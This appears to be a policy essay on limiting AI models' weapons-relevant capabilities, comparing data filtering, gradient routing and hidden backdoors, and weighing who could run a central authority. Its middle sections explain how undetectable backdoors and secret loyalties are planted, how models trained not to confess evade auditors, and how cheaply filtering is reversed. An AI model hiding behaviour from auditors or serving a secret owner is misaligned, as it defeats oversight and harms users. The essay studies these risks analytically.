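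Filtering training data can also make it easier to teach a model to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions, and those that had never seen medical words declined about twice as often as ordinary models, without refusing more questions on other subjects. Models whose data had been filtered by whole document did worse, and refused harmless questions nearly as often as medical ones. A developer could therefore protect a model with both careful filtering and refusal training.

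O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data can keep a model from learning precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not habits such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering suits biology better than robotics, because almost any footage of people walking could help teach a drone to follow someone.

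### Filtered models in other people's hands

Developers already rely on filtering training data when they release model weights. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for the open-weight model it released in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Several makers of specialised biology models have left out data on viruses. It therefore matters a great deal how long the effect of filtering lasts.

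The 10,000 steps of retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.06% as much text as the original training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attempt would take about ten hours on a single advanced chip and cost around $50. Anyone trying this would also need suitable text and some skill in machine learning. Casper's statement was too strong, because a filtered model has a basis for acquiring the capability if somebody supplies the missing data.

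Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran their own test in October 2026 on models that work with proteins instead of ordinary language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which scientists write as a string of letters, and the model learns by guessing letters that the researchers have hidden. A trained model can help predict how a mutation will affect a protein, which is useful for designing medicines and potentially for making a virus more dangerous.

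The team trained models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using a widely copied design called ESM-2. They trained some on all the proteins in a large public collection and others on the collection with viral proteins filtered out. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed those from every virus and its close relatives.

In the largest models, filtering out all viral proteins clearly reduced the ability to predict the effects of mutations in viruses. Across 31 sets of laboratory measurements, the average correlation between prediction and measurement fell by 0.124, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. But on 186 sets of measurements from other proteins, the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered ones.

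The average combines very different results for different viruses. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and some other families showed almost none. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so filtering could remove the most ability there. A filter can't remove ability that a model would not have had anyway, so a low average score after filtering may be due as much to the model's limits as to the filter.

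Filtering became more effective as the models grew, as Rathi and Radford had also found. Larger filtered models still improved at viral proteins, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. Between the smallest and largest sizes, a filtered model gained about 36% as much on viral mutations as an unfiltered one, and about 99% as much on other proteins. So a very large filtered model could still be better at the restricted task than a small unfiltered one.

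The restriction was cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the withheld proteins restored nearly all the lost performance and reduced performance on other proteins only slightly. In the most expensive case, this took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost between $47 and $79.

The cost of restoring a model rose with its size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become an obstacle for much larger models. They have too few figures to show how fast it rises. If the cost grew in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than their largest would cost about $8,000. If it grew with the square of the size, it would cost about $800,000. A small criminal group could afford $8,000. Most people could not afford $800,000, but any government could. Both figures would fall each year as computing gets cheaper.

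The study measured predictions about proteins, not the ability to cause harm, and nobody has worked out how one translates into the other. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes could be chance. It also used public data without counting the effort of finding it, which is fair for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are freely available.

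It would be less fair if the data were secret. The models needed examples from a family of viruses to do well on that family, and learning from other families did not readily make up for missing examples. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for data controls, because someone who downloaded a filtered model but couldn't get the withheld data would have nothing to retrain it on.

For open-weight models, filtering delays misuse somewhat and stops people who lack the skill or data to retrain a model. It is worth doing because it costs developers little and most people who download a model will never try to alter it. But it does not meet Choussat's standard, because one capable person could restore the ability and share the retrained model with everyone else.

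### Knowledge that a developer can switch off

A filtered model lacks the same knowledge no matter who uses it. A developer that wanted to give virologists a model trained on virology, and everyone else a model without it, would have to train two models. With four restricted subjects, it might need as many as 16 to cover every combination. Gradient routing is a way to get all of these from one training run.

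A gradient is the signal used to adjust a network's weights after each batch of text. Normally it reaches the whole network, so knowledge of virology ends up spread across it. With gradient routing, the developer controls which parts of the network change in response to which text.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a version called GRAM, which works in four steps:

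1. The developer sorts the training text into general material and one collection for each restricted subject.
2. It adds a small module to each layer of the network for every restricted subject.
3. During training, general text changes the shared network. Text on virology always changes the virology module, but changes the shared network only some of the time.
4. After training, the developer switches a module on for users who may have that subject, and off or out of the model altogether for everyone else.

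The researchers, most from the company AE Studio and some from Anthropic, tried this on a model with 800 million parameters. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. With the module for a subject turned off, the model did about as badly on that subject as a model never trained on text about it, and about as well on everything else. Training a separate filtered model for each of the five combinations they compared would have taken five times as much computation.

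They also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. GRAM resisted this about as well as data filtering did, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. This was a small attack, though. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the missing knowledge even from a filtered model.

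GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when half the training text had no label. A filter lets unlabelled virology through, and the whole network learns from it. In GRAM, much of that learning seems to collect in the virology module, because the module is already better at the subject. With their modules off, GRAM models predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, while filtered models did as well as one 85% of the way through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar benefit from a related method, which removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

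This matters because no developer can label billions of documents perfectly. But a model that is 60% of the way through its training still knows some virology, though probably less than that figure suggests, because much of what it takes to predict a sentence about viruses is knowledge of ordinary English. Nobody has tested what such a model could do in a laboratory.

A simpler way to serve several groups of users is to train one filtered model and then a small add-on for each restricted subject. In the same experiments, this worked about as well as GRAM when one add-on ran at a time, but its performance usually dropped when several ran together. That drop would matter to a biodefence laboratory that needed both virology and cybersecurity.

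Wybitul has also proposed using modules as an alarm, though this use is still only an idea. The model would learn to turn on its virology module whenever a question called for it, and this would trigger a check of the user's credentials. The check would then depend on the knowledge the model was using, rather than on a weaker program's assessment of the conversation.

For a hosted model, switching off a module is in principle stronger than a refusal, because no clever wording can reach a part of the network that isn't running. But this protection depends on the developer keeping the weights private. A thief who copied the complete model would get every module. A company that released the weights could delete the modules first, which would put it in the same position as a company that released a filtered model.

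Researchers have tested GRAM only on models of up to 5 billion parameters, mostly by measuring how well they predict text. They don't yet know whether the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant would blur the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company uses the method in none of its production models and may never adopt it. A central authority could not order developers to use GRAM today and expect it to work.

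### Could a superhuman medical researcher lack the ability altogether?

The experiments above are worse for medicine than they look. When Maiwald and colleagues report that filtering spared harmless uses, they mean work on proteins that don't come from viruses. They treat the ability to work on viral proteins as something to remove, whether the user wants a weapon or a vaccine. The filter reduced performance most on the family of viruses that includes HIV, so a researcher looking for an HIV drug would have lost the most.

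Rathi and Radford showed that a filter can separate medicine from the neighbouring subject of biology, but a medical researcher needs both. A useful filter would have to make much finer distinctions. For example, it would have to keep knowledge of how the immune system recognises a virus while removing knowledge of how a virus escapes it, and these are almost the same fact. Roland and colleagues accept that separating dangerous abilities from useful ones may be impossible when they overlap this much.

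Even if somebody found a way to draw the line between dangerous and harmless training data, a capable model might still work out what was missing. The evidence from small models is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on unrelated text did nothing to restore the missing biology. But when Maiwald and colleagues gave a filtered protein model further training on harmless, non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of the gap with an unfiltered model that had not had the extra training. On a separate set of viruses, it closed about a third. The model's general knowledge of proteins partly made up for what the filter had removed.

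Models can also learn a surprising amount from a few examples. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned basic French from training on English documents, a few of which quoted some French. They warn that a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. If so, the trend they found would reverse, and filtering would become less effective beyond a certain model size.

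A superhuman researcher makes this problem worse, because its purpose is to discover things that are not in its training data. If it can find a drug that no human has thought of, it can probably rediscover a published fact that was deleted from that data. Filtering also can't remove information about weapons that nobody has invented yet, and those are the ones Choussat worries about most. A model that could invent a new weapon would do so from general knowledge of biology, which the filter has to leave in place.

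An easier way around filtering is to give the model a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and gave their models a passage containing each answer. The models trained on filtered data did well, although they had learned little about the subject. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences, alone or together, withstood a combination of attacks on a downloaded model.

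The researchers note that a user who can find the right passage could also read it without an AI. This is true of a single fact and limits the harm from weak models. It is less reassuring for a superhuman model, which could read thousands of papers, notice what they imply together, and plan the next experiment.

A developer that keeps the weights private can restrict which sources the model may search and monitor its reasoning. Rathi and Radford point out that a filtered model would have to reason at length about a subject it had never learned, which would give a classifier much more text to check than a quick answer from memory. Filtering could therefore be useful even if the model was capable enough to work out the missing knowledge. If users can download the model, they choose its search tools, and the developer can't monitor its reasoning.

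It therefore seems very unlikely that anyone could build a superhuman medical researcher that cannot help with weapons. A narrower system is more realistic. An AI that designs drugs for high blood pressure needs little virology, so a developer could leave most of it out. The public would get many limited tools instead of the single brilliant researcher in Choussat's example, and each tool could still have its own dangers, since even the development of captopril involved toxic compounds.

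If an authority still wanted a model capable of brilliant research, the evidence favours keeping it on guarded servers, with several kinds of safeguard and outside testers who can switch off the safeguards one at a time. This would make successful misuse rarer but not impossible, and it would rule out releasing the model's weights to the public.

### The methods compared

Most of the evidence on unlearning, filtering and gradient routing comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, so the ratings for these methods are the least certain.

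| Method | Works when hosted | Survives release of weights | Spares benign use | Can be unlocked for verified users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Usually, but people have got past it | No | Partly; some models refuse a lot of harmless work | Yes, with a version trained to refuse less |
| Safety classifiers | Usually, and the developer can update them quickly | No; users can leave them out | Partly; they cause false alarms | Yes, by relaxing them for approved accounts |
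| Unlearning | As an extra layer | No; a little retraining restores the knowledge | Mostly, in small models | Only by offering the original model |
| Data filtering | Yes for missing facts, less so if the model can search | For a time; under $100 reversed it in tests | Yes for other subjects, but not for honest work on the filtered one | With a second model or a restricted database |
| Gradient routing | Promising, but no production Claude model uses it | Probably about as well as filtering, if the developer deletes the modules first | About as well as filtering | Yes, by switching a module on |

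## Can a hidden restriction be checked, and can it be turned against users?

Choussat's phrase "backdoored/pre-aligned/monitored" names three methods, and only the backdoor depends on concealment, which makes it hard to check. A hospital that accepts a medical AI with one hidden behaviour cannot easily find out whether it has another.

### What "backdoored" could mean

In *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, the word most likely means a secret condition that makes the medical AI refuse weapons work.

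A hidden restriction could also involve a secret code that would let anyone who had it shut the model down or give it orders that overrode its user's. Or it could involve a channel for reporting users' questions to the authority.

To refuse weapons work, a model has to recognise it, whoever asks and however they phrase the request. This doesn't require a key or a reporting channel, and hiding the restriction doesn't help the model recognise such work. Secrecy might slow attackers, because they wouldn't know what to avoid. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding Fable 5's limits on AI research. But attackers can learn roughly what is restricted by seeing which requests fail, and anyone who has downloaded the model can test it in private for as long as they like. A disclosed restriction would therefore work nearly as well.

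A shutdown key would be most useful if someone discovered a new danger after release. A hosted model doesn't need one, because its developer can switch it off, and the owner of a downloaded copy can keep the shutdown code from reaching it. A reporting channel has a similar weakness, since a hosted model's developer already sees the requests and a model on a disconnected computer can't report anything. Both would give the authority power over ordinary users without adding much protection against weapons.

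### A digital signature as a trigger

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that whoever trains a model can give it a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will find. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company uses a digital signature, the same tool that lets a phone confirm that an update really came from its manufacturer:

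1. The company creates two linked keys. A secret signing key produces signatures, and a verification key can only check them.
2. It builds the verification key into the model, alongside the part that judges loans.
3. The model treats some of the details in each application as a message, and others, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature on that message.
4. In ordinary applications the signature is invalid, so the model judges the loan normally.
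5. The company secretly sells a service that adjusts those details to form a valid signature. When the check succeeds, it overrides the model's judgement and approves the loan.

If one guess in 2^128 produces a valid signature, a tester who had made a trillion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 780 million of finding a valid signature.

"Undetectable" here means that no efficient program can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, if it can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern encryption would fail without them.

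Someone who holds the weights might notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues didn't try to disguise it. That person still couldn't trigger it without the signing key.

A signature would be a poor trigger for weapons refusal because only someone with the signing key could activate it, and an attacker would have neither the key nor a reason to trigger a refusal. A signature is much better suited to making a model obey its secret owner. An authority could also use signatures openly, by having a model refuse advanced virology requests unless an approved laboratory had signed them, although people with a downloaded copy could try to remove the check.

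### What someone with the weights can find

The 2022 paper also describes a backdoor that stays hidden from people who have the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that training uses. No efficient program can distinguish the backdoored network from one trained without tampering, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. But the proof covers only simple networks with a single hidden layer, which are very different from the networks behind modern chatbots.

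*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later extended hidden backdoors to networks with many layers. Even someone with unlimited computing power could not reliably distinguish weights with the backdoor from weights without one. The method works only on networks that meet some restrictive conditions, including a first layer of fixed random numbers. The backdoor lets its owner make the network treat two very different inputs as almost identical, but not make it follow instructions.

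*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models. It assumes that all developers, including honest ones, scramble their models' code with an advanced form of cryptography. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such constructions far from practical.

Attackers who can only add bad examples to someone else's training data are in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that if a model can learn a secret trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In tests on four language models, attacker and defender both succeeded when the rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was hard.

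The defender still needs examples of the trigger, and an auditor may have none. The result also doesn't apply to someone who controls training and can write a secret directly into the weights, as a central authority could.

So nobody has proved that a leading language model could contain a backdoor that is undetectable in this strict sense, but no existing test can prove that a model has no backdoor. If an authority said that refusing weapons work was the only hidden behaviour in its medical AI, users would have to take the authority's word for it.

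### Auditing language models

In the best-known experiment on hidden behaviour in language models, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, as *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. In some cases, training against unsafe behaviour taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were.

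Given this result, a hidden refusal added during central processing might survive a customer's ordinary fine-tuning, but so might a hidden behaviour that harmed the customer. The study didn't test what would happen if somebody who knew the trigger trained specifically against it.

Researchers have since tested whether auditors can find hidden behaviour without knowing what it is. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim of getting high scores from the systems that graded it. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed. In another exercise that year, auditors without access to the weights could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

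In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with 56 models. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Using ordinary chat, the investigator guessed correctly in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which used another AI to write many passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

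Some tools used access to the weights to examine a model's internal activity. They sometimes found behaviours that questioning had missed, but overall they did worse than the best tools that only exchanged text with the model.

In one of the behaviours tested, which was much like a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed this. The investigator used another tool to have the model write the user's side of conversations, and the model repeatedly made up users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with the weaker training against confessing.

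A real audit would be harder in some ways. The investigator was told that every model had something to find, while an auditor of a public medical AI wouldn't know whether there was anything. The investigator also needed only one of its ten guesses to be right. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and today's models would probably do better.

Methods for detecting hidden behaviour are also improving. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that lightly retraining a model on a small, fixed set of examples can reveal it even when the auditor doesn't know the trigger. So far this has worked in controlled settings, and researchers still need to compare it with other methods.

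### Secret loyalties

A model has a secret loyalty if somebody has deliberately made it serve a particular person or group without telling its users, operators or auditors. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned about this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. People who attempt a coup need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems secretly loyal to one leader did those jobs, the leader would need far fewer people.

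A secret loyalty can be much broader than an ordinary backdoor. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that an ordinary backdoor links a trigger to a behaviour the attacker chose in advance. A fully loyal model would have only a goal, and would decide when and how to act on it. Nobody has publicly shown that current methods can produce such a model. The nearest example in a public product is xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* reports that xAI called this unintended.

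Narrower loyalties already work in experiments. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of a small open-weight model to favour one politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician, the model encouraged them to act on those views, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that weren't.

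Using five standard ways of questioning the models, the auditor never found the loyalty without knowing which politician to ask about. Even with that knowledge, no method succeeded more than 17% of the time. Each method was tried only 30 times per model at each level of the auditor's knowledge, so the true success rate could be as high as 10% even where every attempt failed. Lamerton and Roger didn't test methods that use the models' weights, which might do better.

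Checking the training data worked better. Another AI rated how suspicious samples of the data looked. When one in eight training examples was part of the attack, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were part of it. When the share was one in 32, only one of the three samples with the highest rating was, although a single real example could be enough to start an investigation. But a central authority would hold this data, and outsiders could check it only if the authority handed all of it over.

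Auditors can also narrow the search by listing who might plausibly benefit. Suppose they test 200 governments, companies and individuals under 500 conditions each, with 20 conversations per combination:

200 × 500 × 20 = 2,000,000 conversations

If they test only for loyalty to the authority that supplied the model, they need 10,000. Users of a centrally processed model would suspect that authority first, which makes the problem more manageable. But the real condition might not be among the 500, and some models without any secret loyalty also gave answers that looked loyal when the prompts were extreme.

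### Why one power brings the other

An authority that can insert hidden restrictions can also insert secret loyalties, because both require control over training and permission not to tell users. Lamerton and Roger installed a secret loyalty with fine-tuning, the same general method that developers use to teach refusals. An official who asked engineers to add a secret weapons restriction could also ask for something else, and the finished product might look the same from outside.

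Officially permitting hidden restrictions would also make abuse harder to expose. At present, if a researcher finds a concealed trigger in a commercial model, it is a scandal, and the company has to explain itself. Under central processing, the authority could say the trigger was part of the weapons restriction and the details were secret, and the researcher would have no way to show otherwise.

Someone other than the authority's leaders could turn a hidden restriction against users. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) lists foreign governments, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI agents among those who might tamper with a model. If a backdoor is triggered with a key, anyone who steals the key can trigger it. With the 2022 paper's method for hiding a backdoor from people who have the weights, anyone who sees a single triggered input and the original can work out how to trigger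 the backdoor on any other input.

Choussat forecasts that all later AI systems might serve a US-Chinese coalition, which would be a kind of loyalty. People could at least argue about the coalition's goals if it published them, but hiding them would by definition give every later system a secret loyalty.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government asked the public to accept a similar bargain when it announced the Clipper chip. The chip, designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let the police listen with legal authorisation.

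Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts and gave one to NIST and the other to an office in the Treasury Department. At the start of a call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key, and the chip transmitted a copy of it locked with the permanent key. To listen, the police had to obtain both parts of the permanent key and combine them to unlock the temporary one, so neither agency could listen alone.

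Buyers had little reason to want the chip. Encryption without government access was already available, some of it free, and customers abroad were unlikely to choose a phone that American agencies could tap. Criminals could avoid the chip by using other encryption. The two agencies holding the keys were both part of the executive branch, so splitting the keys between them offered limited protection against the government.

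Cryptographers objected that they couldn't examine the cipher because the NSA kept it secret. The government let five outside experts study it, and in 1993 they reported no significant weakness. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw elsewhere in the system. The chip protected the police's copy of the temporary key with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try fake copies until the chip accepted one, then make strongly encrypted calls that the police could not unlock. The chip sold poorly outside government, and by 1996 the plan had failed.

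The public rejected the Clipper chip even though people knew that its backdoor existed, what it was for, and which agencies held the keys. A secret backdoor in a medical AI would require more trust.

### GPS Selective Availability

The US government had more success with an open restriction on satellite navigation. Through the 1990s, under a policy called Selective Availability, it deliberately added errors to civilian GPS broadcasts, mostly in the satellites' clock signals. This left civilian positions accurate to only about 100 metres. Military receivers had keys that removed the errors.

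Civilians knew about the restriction and could measure it by placing a receiver at a known location and comparing that location with the position the receiver reported. They could also work around it, because a fixed station could use the same comparison to calculate the current error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. The US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations.

President Bill Clinton ended Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of the civilian GPS signal, in early May 2000. It had become less useful as more users were able to correct the errors, while aviation, emergency services and businesses increasingly wanted accuracy. The armed forces had also shown that they could deny GPS in a particular region, so they no longer needed to degrade it for the whole world. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, which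 gave users a stronger assurance than a promise to leave it switched off.

GPS was easier to restrict than AI because the government owned every satellite and could change the signal at any time, which it can't do with a downloaded model. But the GPS policy shows that a government can restrict a dual-use technology for a decade, while giving approved users full access, without deceiving anyone about what they are getting.

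### How could users check?

The authority could publish a specification that lists what the model refuses and states that it has no other hidden behaviour. Users could confirm the listed refusals by trying them, and anyone who found an unlisted trigger could call it a breach. But the specification would not prove that the model had no other hidden behaviour, and attackers would also learn something from the list.

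Independent auditors could look for unlisted behaviour, ideally with the weights, the training data and early versions of the model. Several audits are better than one, though perhaps not by as much as it seems. If each audit had a 58% chance of finding a hidden behaviour, and the audits failed independently, the chance that at least one of four would find it is:

1 − 0.42^4 ≈ 0.97, or 97%

Audits tend to fail on the same behaviours, so repeating a method that can't find a behaviour won't help much. In *AuditBench*, the investigator using ordinary chat identified a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but identified a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17.

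Auditors would also need tools that the authority did not supply. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor into a safety classifier. Banerjee and Aarne recommend tests led by the US government, which makes sense against foreign attackers, but if the government ran the authority, someone else would have to do the testing.

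Reproducible training would let outsiders check how the authority made the model, either by rerunning the training or by demanding a mathematical proof that the authority had followed the published method. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that either check must cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone can be enough to plant a backdoor. Rivals such as the United States and China could generate these numbers together. If each sealed a random number before seeing the other's, and they then combined the two, the result would be random as long as at least one of them was honest.

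However, rerunning a large training run could cost as much as the original, and the mathematical proofs take far more computing than the training. A rerun also reproduces anything harmful in the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, a 2026 study, Andrew Draganov and colleagues trained models to favor the United Kingdom using data from which they had removed every open reference to the country. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an AI judge told exactly how the attack worked still couldn't prevent it. Favoring a country is far simpler than planning to serve its government, but the experiment shows that people can't certify a dataset just by reading it.

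Users could also try to remove hidden behaviour without finding it first. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is sometimes possible, depending on the mathematical structure of the correct answers. Answers to open-ended medical questions have no obvious structure of that kind. A method that removed every hidden behaviour would also remove a hidden weapons restriction, so the authority would have reason to forbid it.

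If the authority insisted on having a key, it could split the key among several parties. Suppose five custodians each hold a share, any three can use the key together, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single custodian. The benefit depends on choosing custodians who don't all answer to the same government, as the Clipper chip's custodians did. Splitting a key protects people only from misuse of that key, and whoever trained the model could have built in a second one.

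## Who would run the central authority, and what would limit its power?

The closest precedent for central processing is the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a plan for atomic energy that the US government published in March 1946, seven months after it bombed Hiroshima. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries and companies would do the safer work under licence. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee responsible for the plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, led its consultants, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

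The consultants preferred ownership to inspection because the same plant can supply a power station or a bomb. An inspector at a national plant has to guess which one its owner intends. If only the Authority may run such plants, an inspector who finds one run by anyone else has found a violation, whatever the owner's motives.

### Denatured fuel

The Authority would let countries run some reactors on "denatured" fuel that it supplied. This was uranium or plutonium mixed with other forms of the same element, so that it still produced heat but was much harder to make into a bomb. Choussat's medical AI follows the same idea and would still invent drugs but couldn't help with weapons.

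In April 1946, after some newspapers took denaturing for a complete solution, the State Department published a clarification by a group of scientists, including Oppenheimer, who said that a system based on denaturing alone would not be safe enough. They were right to be cautious, because denaturing works fairly well for uranium but badly for plutonium. Most power stations now use uranium fuel that nobody can make into a bomb without enriching it further. However, the US government has disclosed that it successfully tested a nuclear device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962.

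### Why the Soviet Union refused

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift penalties for countries that broke the rules, and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto these penalties. He also backed away from outright ownership of the mines. Acheson thought the penalties were pointless, because punishing a major power would mean war whatever the treaty's terms.

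The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first, and wanted to keep the veto. Soviet leaders expected America's allies to outvote them in the Authority, and did not want foreign inspectors travelling around their country. Stalin had already ordered a Soviet bomb. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

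A central authority for AI would face the same dispute over who gives something up first. The situation is better than in 1946 in one respect, because the United States and China both have strong AI developers and neither has a monopoly. But American companies are still some months ahead, so China could reasonably suspect that an agreement was meant to keep it behind.

### What software changes

The comparison fails mainly because people can copy software. A guard who counts fuel rods will notice if one is missing, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. A group that steals enough uranium for one bomb also can't give each of its allies enough for another, whereas a group that steals a model can give copies to everyone.

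Restricting an AI model is also much easier to undo than denaturing uranium. To make denatured uranium usable in a bomb, a country needs an enrichment plant, which is expensive and hard to hide. Maiwald and colleagues restored a filtered protein model for less than $80. Imperfect denaturing was tolerable under the 1946 plan because reversing it would take long enough for other countries to notice and respond. An authority that released the weights of a restricted AI might get no warning that someone was undoing the restriction.

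Advanced chips are more like uranium than AI models are, because a government can count chips. Under a modern version of the 1946 plan, the central authority might therefore own or license the largest computing centres without controlling the software. That would help against people who train their own models, but much less against people who run stolen ones, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

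### Companies as the authority

AI companies have the models and the engineers who understand them, and their access programmes have given them practice in deciding who may use what. But they have no power over their rivals, and they make money from the products they would have to restrict.

The US government still relies heavily on AI companies' cooperation. President Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a safety accord on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control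 Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

Companies also try to influence the laws that would bind them. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. In September, a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had asked the Senate to have the government, not the companies, set binding standards. ARI (2026), a campaign group for AI regulation, published the coalition's letter.

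### A national regulator

A government can quickly compel the companies under its jurisdiction, as the United States did in June 2026. On 2 June, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up a voluntary review of the most capable models and disclaimed any intention to license them. Ten days later, a confidential letter from the Commerce Department to Anthropic imposed export controls on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented because it applied export controls to AI models and to the mere use of them.

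Two weeks later, OpenAI was more careful, giving GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request and sharing their names with officials. It got approval for a wide release on 8 July. The Commerce Department had withdrawn its order against Anthropic on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The administration reportedly finished its rules for reviewing models in early August but did not publish them. In October, Conner (2026) still could not say in *The Many Open Questions* which models the rules covered.

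*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says the review is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, likewise calls it an involuntary approval regime. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that officials acted after the models were on sale, without agreed thresholds, apparently because Amazon had reported a jailbreak.

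So a form of central processing briefly existed in the United States. It was fast, secret and hard to challenge, and its legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving a foreigner a model's weights probably counts as exporting technology, but that answering a foreigner's question over the internet probably doesn't, because the user never sees the weights. The government could reply that users can distil a model from its answers, but that argument is difficult to make because, under the government's own past rules, potential access to a technology is not the same as its release. Just Security argues that a president can't impose mandatory licensing unless a statute allows it.

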